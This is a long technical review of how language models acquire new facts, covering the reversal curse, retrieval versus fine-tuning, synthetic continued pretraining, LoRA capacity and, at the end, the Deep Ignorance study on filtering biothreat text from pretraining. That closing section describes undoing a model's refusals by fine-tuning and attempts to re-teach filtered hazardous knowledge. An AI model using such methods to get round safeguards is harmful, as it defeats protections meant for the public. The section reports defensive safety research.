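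Next-token prediction is probably the cause. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to predict the film from the director, but not the director from the film. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models failed in the same way. Rewording new facts is the usual advice, but it doesn't help if every paraphrase keeps the same order.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. But Llama 1 models without any such training were also much better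 at naming the parent than the child.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even after pretraining on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. They suggest training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The training objective also matters. *The Reversal Curse* concerns models that learn by predicting the next token. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero.

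Models can easily reverse a statement when the original is in the prompt. Retrieval therefore supplies the fact and also lets the model use the text in ways its training never covered.

### The same information in the prompt and in training

Ordinary comparisons with retrieval can't isolate this advantage because their results also depend on how well the search works. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues removed the search by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or putting the dataset in its prompt. They asked the same questions in both cases.

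In the test on invented celebrities, the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, scoring well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description.

The differences were smaller in other tests. One dataset contained pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models drew such conclusions more often than chance, but models given the statements in the prompt did much better.

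Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer some answers from related facts. If a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may connect eagles to birds without having read that eagles are birds. This is encouraging because the facts in real documents are usually related. For some categories, though, the training text stated only which larger category they belonged to, and questions about these remained difficult with either method.

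The researchers then used the model's ability to reason from information in its prompt to improve its fine-tuning. Before training, a model rephrased and reversed each sentence. It also read each document together with the rest of the dataset and wrote out inferences from them. The researchers added this text to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the larger dataset did about as well on the celebrity reversals as one with the original data in its prompt, and it did better on some other tests.

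The added text contained only conclusions that already followed from the original text. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore failed because the model couldn't use the information in its training data, even though that information was enough to derive the answers. Generating the conclusions takes extra computation before training, but the model no longer needs the documents when it answers.

These results all come from one model, which is now old, and mostly from invented words and implausible facts. The researchers expect that more natural names would help the model use text in its prompt, which would widen the gap between this approach and ordinary fine-tuning.

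### One fact or two

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports little sign that a model that passes a reversal test after better training has learned a single fact that works in both directions. The study compared ordinary next-token training with methods that hide part of a sentence and train the model to fill it in. In one of these methods, the open model Gemma 3 4B read a sentence with some words hidden and learned to predict the complete sentence.

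Ordinary training produced almost no correct reversals. After training with hidden words, Gemma got 45 percent right on the invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons between nonsense words. BERT, an older model designed to fill in blanks, scored 86.4 and 60.2 percent on the same two tests.

The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the first item in a fact, such as a director's name at the start of a sentence. Accuracy on reversals fell to zero in both models. A model must have practiced predicting the director to answer "Who directed this film?"

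Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states that Gemma produced for a fact and for its reverse. These were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a pair of states came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection might exist.

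Training on reversed sentences may help because it teaches the model a second association, without giving it a more flexible understanding of the first. If so, developers who fine-tune a model have to anticipate how people will ask for each fact.

### Where retrieval fails

The accuracy of a system that depends on retrieval is limited by the quality of its search. In tests by Soudani and colleagues, the best search method ranked the right PopQA page first 59.4 percent of the time and in the top five 87.6 percent of the time. Supplying more pages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text to read. For a model with 250 million parameters, supplying three pages raised accuracy from 53.4 to 56.7 percent, and supplying five brought no further gain.

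Ovadia and colleagues tried retrieving between one and five passages and found no number that worked best across subjects or models. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on chemistry questions ranged from 28 percent with one passage to 38 percent with five, compared with 37 percent without retrieval. In their main comparison on the MMLU subjects, they report the best of the five settings in each case. Developers have to choose a setting before they know which will work best, so they will probably get a somewhat smaller gain.

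How a system divides documents also affects accuracy. In the experiment with 117 news articles, retrieving five pieces of up to 512 tokens gave clearly lower accuracy than retrieving one whole article. A piece may leave out who a person is or which event the article describes. Whole documents avoid this but must fit in the prompt, so Abonizio and colleagues excluded articles of more than 3,500 tokens.

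Retrieved text that isn't needed can also distract a model. When the same researchers added news articles to questions from seven unrelated tests of reasoning and general knowledge, this lowered average accuracy more than all but one of the training methods did. The test is harsh because a well-designed system could skip the search when no document looks relevant. But the system has to detect such cases, while a fine-tuned model can answer from memory.

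Retrieval is probably least suited to questions whose answers are spread over many documents. Suppose a company asks which of its suppliers missed a deadline more than twice last year. The answer may depend on hundreds of reports, and a search that returns the four or five best matches will miss most of them. Fine-tuning on all the reports would at least expose the model to every missed deadline, though the results on reversals and combined facts give little reason to expect the model to count the missed deadlines correctly.

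None of these comparisons tests this case well. Yang and colleagues asked questions that combine several facts, but all the facts for each news question came from one short passage that a single search result could contain. Putting a whole collection of documents in the prompt also becomes harder as the collection grows. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in the prompt because Gemini made more errors with longer prompts.

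### Open-book scores and stored knowledge

When a fine-tuned model is compared with a retrieval system, the fine-tuned model usually has to answer from its weights alone, while the retrieval system can consult documents. This comparison is fair if a company only wants correct answers, but it is a misleading way to measure how much a model has learned.

Retrieval helps even when the model has already trained on the retrieved text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, then let them retrieve passages either from that pretraining data or from text the models hadn't trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from the pretraining data gave 72 to 92 percent of the improvement that retrieving new text gave.

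Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from easier access to information rather than new information. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they fail to recall. Mistral scores 50 percent after fine-tuning and 87 percent with retrieval, and some of that gap may come from facts that training stored in the weights but the model couldn't produce when asked.

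The size of that share is uncertain. Singh and colleagues measured the improvement by how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, and smaller models gained more. When they counted correct choices instead, larger, longer-trained models gained more. Their models had also been trained on the familiar text during a long pretraining run, and a short fine-tuning run may store less.

A developer can achieve only so much by leaving a subject out of a model's training data, because the model may still be able to answer questions about it from a text in the prompt. Short fine-tuning runs on a few Wikipedia passages provide little evidence about whether longer training on much more text could add the missing subject to the model's weights.

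## Continued pretraining on large and small domain corpora

The fine-tuning runs that did worse than retrieval used very little text, such as Wikipedia passages about four months of news or 117 newspaper articles. Developers who adapt a model to a whole field usually continue its pretraining on billions of tokens. Those who have only a few documents can use another model to expand them into a much larger corpus. Both methods can add knowledge to the weights, and the second has performed almost as well as retrieval on some tests. Many of the failures described so far therefore seem to have occurred because the text was too short or too uniform, rather than because trained models are generally unable to learn more.

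The gains from large corpora are often surprisingly small, though, because a strong base model already knows much of what is in them.

### Models trained on the text of one field

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) lists the corpora used to train some well-known domain models, all from 2024 or earlier. The counts exclude repeated passes through the same text.

| Model | Field | Parameters | Tokens of training text |
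|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Medicine | 13 billion | 14.9 billion |
| Minerva | Science and mathematics | 8 to 540 billion | 26 to 38.5 billion |
| SaulLM-7B | Law | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| MediTron | Medicine | 7 and 70 billion | 46.7 billion |
| Llemma | Mathematics | 7 and 34 billion | 50 to 55 billion |
| DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | 7 billion | 500 billion |
| Larger SaulLM models | Law | 54 and 141 billion | 520 billion |
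| Code Llama | Programming | 7 to 34 billion | 520 to 620 billion |

Even HEAL's corpus is more than 40,000 times the size of the question-and-answer set that Kaplan and colleagues used to study forgetting. But these figures don't measure how many facts the models learned, because a programming corpus mostly teaches a skill, and a medical corpus repeats many facts the base model has already seen.

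### RedSage, a cybersecurity model

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) built a cybersecurity corpus from FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. They trained a small classifier to find documents about cybersecurity, and it selected 125 million, containing 89.8 billion tokens. They then mixed in general educational text as replay, at a ratio of 30 percent, and removed near-duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens. To limit the cost, they split this text into 20 parts by date and stopped training after five, or 11.7 billion tokens. If the educational text kept its share throughout, about 8 billion of those tokens were about cybersecurity.

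They also collected about 850 million tokens from sources they trusted, including reference frameworks, tutorials and software manuals. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for one pass over all the new text, which was about 1/3,000 the size of the 36 trillion tokens used in the model's original pretraining.

The researchers tested the base model and three further-trained versions on nine existing cybersecurity tests and six general ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

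| Model | Cybersecurity tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 80.81 | 70.86 |
| Trained on the web text | 82.66 | 69.31 |
| Trained on the curated text | 84.45 | 69.58 |
| Trained on both | 84.56 | 69.23 |

Continued pretraining on both corpora raised cybersecurity scores by 3.75 points but lowered general test scores by 1.63 points, despite the replay. The curated text alone produced almost all of the gain, with less than a tenth as many tokens as the web text. The choice of documents seems to have mattered more than their number for teaching a field.

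Most of the improvement came from two of the nine tests. Accuracy rose from 63.5 to 78.4 percent on a test of matching known software vulnerabilities to their standard weakness categories, and from 75.1 to 87.2 percent on a test from a set about industrial control systems. Scores on the other seven tests rose by just under one point on average. The curated text included public frameworks of the kind that define such weakness categories, so the training may mainly have filled gaps in the model's knowledge of a classification system.

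Suryanto and colleagues also had other models write 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the curated documents. After training on the documents, the model's accuracy on these questions rose only from 84.24 to 85.05 percent. The base model could already answer most of the questions, which left little room for improvement. Training on each document once, in its original wording, is also a poor way to teach a model the remaining facts, as the biography experiments showed.

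The paper's abstract reports larger improvements, of up to 5.59 points on cybersecurity tests and 5.05 on general ones. These are for chat versions of RedSage, which had also gone through SFT on 266,000 generated conversations about cybersecurity and on general instruction data. The first figure compares RedSage with Qwen's chat model of the same size, and the second with the best competing model on the general tests, which was another cybersecurity model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of continued pretraining. The general gain must have come from the later stages, since continued pretraining had lowered the general average.

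A larger general model can also make up for a lack of specialized training. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as RedSage, scored 82.3 percent on the cybersecurity tests, about one percentage point more than the best RedSage chat model. But RedSage is much cheaper to run, and an organization can run it on its own computers, which matters when questions involve confidential security data.

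### Do medical models beat their own base models?

A dispute over medical models centers on whether the base model already knows the field. The developers of MediTron, BioMistral and similar models trained a general model further on biomedical text and reported better scores on medical questions. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) doubt that the extra training caused the improvement.

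They criticize the earlier comparisons for three reasons. Some developers never compared their medical model with the model they built it from. Some adapted the two models to the test differently, as when MediTron's developers fine-tuned their model on exam questions and compared it with a rival that was only prompted. Most used one fixed prompt for every model, although a small change in wording or examples can change scores a lot and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

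Jeong and colleagues compared each of ten medical language models with the base model it was built from. They chose the prompt format and worked examples separately for each model, based on what did best on a set of validation questions. They counted a win only if it was statistically significant, which they tested by resampling the test results many times.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the first version of the study, compared seven medical models with their base models. The medical models won 12.1 percent of comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. The extended version added questions about real clinical notes. On these, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7 percent, tied 16.7 percent and lost 56.7 percent.

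The medical models did somewhat better after the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's own training questions. They then had a significant advantage on medical knowledge questions, averaging only 1.6 percent in accuracy, but none on clinical notes.

A likely reason is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. Most developers of medical models use PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and the makers of general models rarely disclose whether their pretraining data included it. Base models have also improved quickly. At the time of the study, the general 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outranked a specialized medical model with 70 billion parameters on a public leaderboard.

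The study is good evidence that many released medical models were no better than the models they came from. It is weaker evidence about continued pretraining itself, because the ten models were trained very differently. Only four were trained mainly on research papers or clinical guidelines. Three were trained largely on question-and-answer sets and instructions, one on a mixture that included ordinary chat conversations, and the developers of the other two did not disclose their data. The tests also use multiple-choice questions about well-documented knowledge. A model that gains nothing on a licensing exam might still have learned obscure facts that the exam doesn't cover.

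RedSage passes the first of these checks, since its developers compared it with its own base model. Its two large gains are probably too big to be explained by the choice of prompt. Most of its other gains are small enough that they might count as ties under a test like Jeong and colleagues'.

### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Testing whether continued pretraining can add knowledge is easier with documents that the base model doesn't know. Yang, Band and colleagues chose 265 articles and short books, ranging from science fiction to journalism. They contain 1.3 million tokens, about 1/11,000 the size of HEAL's corpus. The documents come with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers added each document's title and author to its questions so that they would make sense without the text. GPT-4 answered 51.3 percent correctly without the document and 86.1 percent with it in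 the prompt, so the material was fairly obscure even to a leading model of the time.

Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to turn each document into a large number of new ones. It has two steps:

1. The model reads the document and lists its important entities, meaning people, places, objects and ideas.
2. The model receives the document again with two or three of the entities, and writes a text about how they are related in it. The researchers repeat this for many pairs and triples.

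For example, the first step might extract "vector" and "linear space" from a linear algebra textbook, and the second might produce an explanation that a vector is an element of a linear space. The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, each of which would be discussed differently, whereas a page can be rephrased in only a limited number of ways.

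The researchers used GPT-4 to write 455 million tokens of synthetic text, or 350 for every token of the original. That is about 1.7 million tokens for a typical document of 5,000. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B with two passes through the synthetic text, along with some general text as replay. This training did not include the test questions, and the model had no access to the documents during the test.

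| Model and what it could consult | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, from memory | 39.49% |
| GPT-4, from memory | 51.30% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, from memory | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, with retrieval | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 with the whole document | 86.09% |

Training on the original documents alone made Llama 3 slightly worse, even though Yang, Band and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the amount of replay. They suggest that heavy training on a small, narrow corpus damages the model's general command of English, and that the model learns little from a single statement of each fact. They also had GPT-4 rephrase the documents repeatedly, with prompts for three levels of difficulty. Accuracy rose with the number of rephrased tokens, but much more slowly than with EntiGraph. They stopped at 38 million tokens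 and so did not test rephrasing at EntiGraph's full 455 million, though its curve gave little reason to expect it to catch up.

EntiGraph raised accuracy by 16.73 points and retrieval raised it by 20.86, so training delivered 80 percent of the gain from having the documents available. This is much better than the results of earlier fine-tuning experiments, and retrieval had nearly ideal conditions, since the right document appeared among the top eight passages for 99.6 percent of the questions. But GPT-4's score of 86 percent shows that the documents contain much more than Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, could use through either training or retrieval.

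Combining the two methods scored 2.25 points higher than retrieval alone. The gain is small, but in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning had made models worse at using retrieved passages. The difference may come from the greater variety of the text, the replay, or both. Yang, Band and colleagues also gave the model some SFT on following instructions, after which it could summarize a document given only its title and author. Its longer summaries covered more of the document's main points, with only a few more false claims. When the model trained on the original documents was given the same SFT, its longer summaries mostly added false claims.

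### Was the model learning from the documents or from GPT-4?

A model that trains on GPT-4's writing might pick up GPT-4's knowledge rather than the contents of the books. This can't explain the whole result, because the trained model scored higher than GPT-4 did from memory. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports a more direct test in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about as capable as the model being trained, wrote the synthetic text. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text at every corpus size, so using a stronger model to write the text evidently helps. But the method doesn't depend on it, because accuracy rose at the same rate and, with 334 million tokens, still passed GPT-4's score from memory.

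Synthetic text can also contain mistakes, which the model would learn. In a random sample of 150 sentences from the EntiGraph corpus, 53 percent expressed an interpretation or opinion. The source documents supported 94.4 percent of the rest. The sample is small and the researchers labeled the sentences themselves, but the estimate implies that about one sentence in 40 makes a factual claim that the source documents don't support. That may be tolerable for stories and magazine articles. The error rate could be higher for research papers, which are harder for the model generating the text to understand, and errors would matter more there.

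The thesis also reports a test on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, totaling only 124,000 tokens. Training on about 32 million tokens of synthetic text raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26 to 53.87 percent, a third of the gain on the original corpus. The questions were harder, some had several correct answers, and models trained on only a few million synthetic tokens often failed to answer in the required format.

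### Why the gains should eventually stop

Over the range tested, EntiGraph's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens:

accuracy = a + b × log(synthetic tokens)

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the corpus adds the same number of points. Growing the corpus from 4.55 million to 45.5 million tokens takes about 41 million extra tokens, and gaining the same number of points again takes another 409.5 million.

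Yang, Band and colleagues explain this curve with a simplified model of learning in which entities are points and each relation stated in the documents is a link between two of them. Suppose a story mentions in one place that a ship belongs to a company and in another that the company belongs to Mrs. Lee. A language model that trains on the story memorizes both links but doesn't work out that the ship is ultimately Mrs. Lee's. Eventually, EntiGraph picks the ship and Mrs. Lee as a pair. The writing model has the story in its prompt, so it can follow the chain and state the missing link, which the language model then memorizes too.

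If t is the number of synthetic texts so far, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

known links = p + C × (1 − average of (1 − a)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the documents state, and C is the share of pairs connected by a chain of stated links. For each connected pair, a is the chance that a new synthetic text supplies its link, and the average is over these pairs. A link that lies on many chains has a high a and enters the corpus early, while one at the end of a long chain may take a very long time.

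In their simulation, 100 entities each have about three stated links, so p, the share of pairs linked directly, is 3 percent. With that many links, chains connect roughly 88 percent of the pairs. The known share therefore climbs from 3 percent to about 90 percent, quickly at first and then for a long stretch in what looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It then levels off, because rewriting the documents can't supply relations that don't follow from them.

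The real results fit this formula closely but show no plateau up to 455 million tokens, so the plateau remains a prediction. A formula with this many adjustable quantities could fit many smooth curves, so the good fit only modestly supports this account. Still, the account agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that writing out the implications of a dataset before training lets the model use them. It also explains how the model can gain from a corpus that contains no new information.

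### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead prompt a model to suggest study strategies for each document and then apply each strategy separately. For a historical article, the model might arrange the events on a timeline. For other documents, it might paraphrase, write quiz questions, draw analogies or connect the contents to related subjects. In one version, the prompt also specifies the kind of test to expect, such as a trivia competition, and the model generates possible questions before choosing its strategies.

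The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of such text, with 10 percent general pretraining data as replay, and compared this with training on the same amount of text produced in other ways. One test, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 deliberately obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Another, FinanceBench, asks about companies' financial reports. Some of its questions only require finding information, while others need calculation or other reasoning. The table gives percent accuracy.

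| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, test unknown | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, test known | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
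| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Unlike the EntiGraph questions, these weren't multiple choice, so guessing contributed little. Paraphrasing stopped helping early, and generated questions and answers stopped helping later, but Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words. Knowing the type of test in advance made little difference, so the method's success doesn't seem to depend on anticipating the questions.

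On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well without the article as the base model did with the right article in its prompt, partly because the base model made poor use of the article. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 answered 90.6 percent of the same questions correctly when given the article. On the full set of FinanceBench questions, which includes some that require reasoning, putting the document in the prompt still worked much better than relying on training.

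The SimpleWikiQA result may also overstate how much the model learned from scratch. Lin and colleagues point out that every major language model was pretrained on these Wikipedia articles, probably several times. Some of the facts may already have been in the weights in a form the model couldn't recall, so the result doesn't show that the method could teach a subject absent from the pretraining data.

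Nobody has directly compared Active Reading with EntiGraph on these tests. Lin and colleagues credit EntiGraph with better generalization than training on generated questions and answers, but left it out because it had scored lower than that method in its developers' experiments.

### A trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia

The articles used to build SimpleWikiQA make up only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When the researchers trained on 16 times as many articles, still less than 2 percent of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Learning facts about many subjects seems to make each fact harder to recall, at least with typical fine-tuning settings.

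Two changes largely solved the problem. The researchers raised the learning rate closer to its pretraining level so the model could change enough to store more. This damaged its existing abilities, so they also added much more ordinary pretraining text. In the largest of these runs, the articles needed for the test made up only 2.5 percent of the training text, with the rest split evenly between other rewritten articles and general text. The model trained on the target articles for as many steps as before, and its accuracy on them returned to the original level. Its score on a separate question-answering test also recovered.

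The general text contained little or nothing about the test questions, so it must have helped in some other way. The study doesn't establish how, but the text may have preserved the model's overall ability to recall facts while the weights changed.

The researchers then rewrote all 6 million articles into a trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The resulting model, WikiExpert, has 8 billion parameters. According to Lin and colleagues, it answers factual questions better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Both larger models date from 2024, and WikiExpert's advantage is limited to the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia. Even so, the result is strong evidence that small models normally hold far fewer facts than they could.

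Training on a trillion tokens is not fine-tuning in the ordinary sense. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the added text equals about 7 percent of that, before counting the general text mixed in. The result shows that the limits of short fine-tuning runs can be overcome with additional resources, most of which go into generating text and training on it.

### How much old text to mix in

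Zucchet and colleagues found that replay helped small models recover old facts but couldn't prevent the initial loss. Developers of full-size models still rely on it heavily. RedSage used a replay ratio of 30 percent, and Active Reading raised the ratio from 10 percent in its small runs to about half in its largest.

*EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) adapted Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter chat model, to Earth science and satellite observation for the European Space Agency. The researchers considered their corpus of 5.3 billion tokens too small for continued pretraining alone. In early trials, the high learning rates needed to teach the model facts also made it worse at following instructions. This is harder to avoid with a chat model than with a base model like the one behind RedSage, because a chat model has more trained behavior to lose.

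To solve this, the researchers alternated between long documents and examples of instructions with answers, and included general material, or replay, in both. Replay made up half of the 10 billion tokens of long text and 60 percent of the 23.5 billion tokens of instruction data, so about 57 percent of the mixture was not about Earth science. Active Reading produced most of the long domain text, and only a small part was unedited. Because different mixtures favored either domain knowledge or general ability, the researchers trained ten versions of the model and averaged their weights.

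The final model correctly answered 96.4 percent of single-answer multiple-choice questions about the field, up from 83.5 percent for the original Mistral model. Other language models scored its free-form answers, given without any supporting text, at 96.4 out of 100, up from 91.8. Average scores on every category of general tests stayed the same or rose. These results are better than RedSage's on both counts, but most of the domain text in the mixture was instruction data, much of it questions and answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice at answering questions, as it may in the earlier experiments with SFT on multiple-choice questions.

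Atrio and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters and methods that limit how the weights change, and found that replay with weight averaging gave the best balance. This fits the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose weight-based methods preserved little of the old knowledge. The finding doesn't show how replay compares with self-distillation, which needs no old training data.

### How many facts an adapter can hold

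All the successful models so far were trained on a lot of text, and training updated all the weights in the main versions of RedSage and EVE. Many people who adapt a model only have the resources to train a LoRA adapter, which might add too few weights to store many facts.

Researchers disagree about how serious this restriction is. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) describes two findings that seem to conflict. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, but John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that it can match full fine-tuning if the adapter covers enough of the model's layers.

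Counting facts doesn't settle the matter, because facts differ in size. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* treats each question with its answer as one fact, but an answer that names one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits to store, while an arbitrary eight-digit number takes about 26.6. Tan and colleagues therefore measured capacity in bits. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Every token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can't predict any of it from its knowledge of language. For each sequence, they calculated

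memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ of the probability the model gives the sequence)

and counted a negative result as zero. If the model has memorized a sequence perfectly, it gives it a probability of 1 and the result is 704. They added up the bits for all the sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped growing. The table shows the results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters.

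| Weights trained | Number of trained weights | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The rank r sets the size of an adapter's two matrices. A large adapter stores almost as much per weight as full fine-tuning does, which supports Schulman's position. Very small adapters and those on attention layers alone store 40 to 50 percent less per weight, which is closer to what Biderman and colleagues found. All of these adapters train far fewer weights than full fine-tuning does.

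The difference between feed-forward and attention layers was greater in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per weight and one of nearly the same size on the attention layers stored only 0.53. This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues' models learned almost no new facts when only their attention layers were trained.

A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has 1.15 million weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stored 2 bits in each, or 2.3 million bits in total, and its capacity was still rising when training stopped. Each invented person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has five independent attributes, which together contain about 47 bits. By this rough estimate, the adapter could on paper hold the details of nearly 50,000 people. The million invented towns that Kaplan and colleagues taught to a model of this size contain about 7.6 million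 bits, which is too many for this adapter but should fit in one of rank 4.

An adapter therefore probably has enough room for a company's product list or the contents of a few hundred documents. It may not have enough for a corpus the size of RedSage's, though it is hard to estimate how many bits of such a corpus are new to the base model. In an additional experiment, Suryanto and colleagues did improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by training an adapter on part of their data.

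The estimate is an upper limit in other respects. Random sequences took long training to memorize, and early measurements in Tan and colleagues' main experiment were 14 to 34 percent below the final ones. A model that can recite a sequence may also still fail to answer reworded questions, so an adapter needs varied training text as much as a full model does.

The training objective also matters. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some training examples and trained the same adapter with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92 percent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of those in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none. GRPO can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one, and a model that has never seen an eight-digit secret has about one chance in 100 million of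 guessing it.

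## Fine-tuning on hazardous knowledge a model never saw: Deep Ignorance

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on having taught it to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who downloads them can undo the refusals with a short fine-tuning run. Another approach is data filtering, which removes text about a hazardous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then teach it. The earlier experiments suggest that this could be hard, since short training runs add new facts slowly and models often can't use them afterwards.

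O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether this difficulty can protect a model in practice. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released the study in August 2025. They removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining corpus, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The models learned some of it, but after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning they still scored below a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

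### Removing a subject from the pretraining data

The corpus contained more than 400 million documents, too many for people to check, so the filtering was automated and had two stages. First, a program searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. Then a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. This stage could keep harmless documents that contained the listed terms, such as advice to cover your mouth when you cough. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

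In a check on labeled documents, the list of terms flagged 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless.

The researchers tried two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5 percent.

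Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to make up for the removed documents. All the models had the same design and training settings, so differences in their scores should come from the removed documents.

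Few outside researchers can afford this kind of comparison, since each version of the filter requires pretraining a new model. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. Several large developers have mentioned filtering hazardous text from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

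### A test that rewards choosing the longest answer

Researchers can't publish a test made of dangerous facts, so they test proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts close to the hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that biologists and other experts had written for this purpose. A model that knows little of this material probably knows little of the dangerous material either. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because causing harm would take much more than answering such questions.

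The test also has a flaw that makes models look more knowledgeable than they are. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest option, without reading the question, scores 46 percent. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent, only about 7 points higher.

The researchers showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, to find which questions could be answered from the options alone. The models chose correctly between 50 and 55 percent of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868 for a stricter multiple-choice test.

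They also made a version with no visible options. The model receives only the question, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each of the four candidate answers, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't pick one for looking more careful or complete than the rest. This version has 1,076 questions and excludes any that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

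The flaw noticeably affects scores. The strongly filtered model got 49 percent of the discarded questions right, almost twice the rate expected from guessing, even though its training data contained very little on the subject. It scored about 35 percent on the 868 stricter questions.

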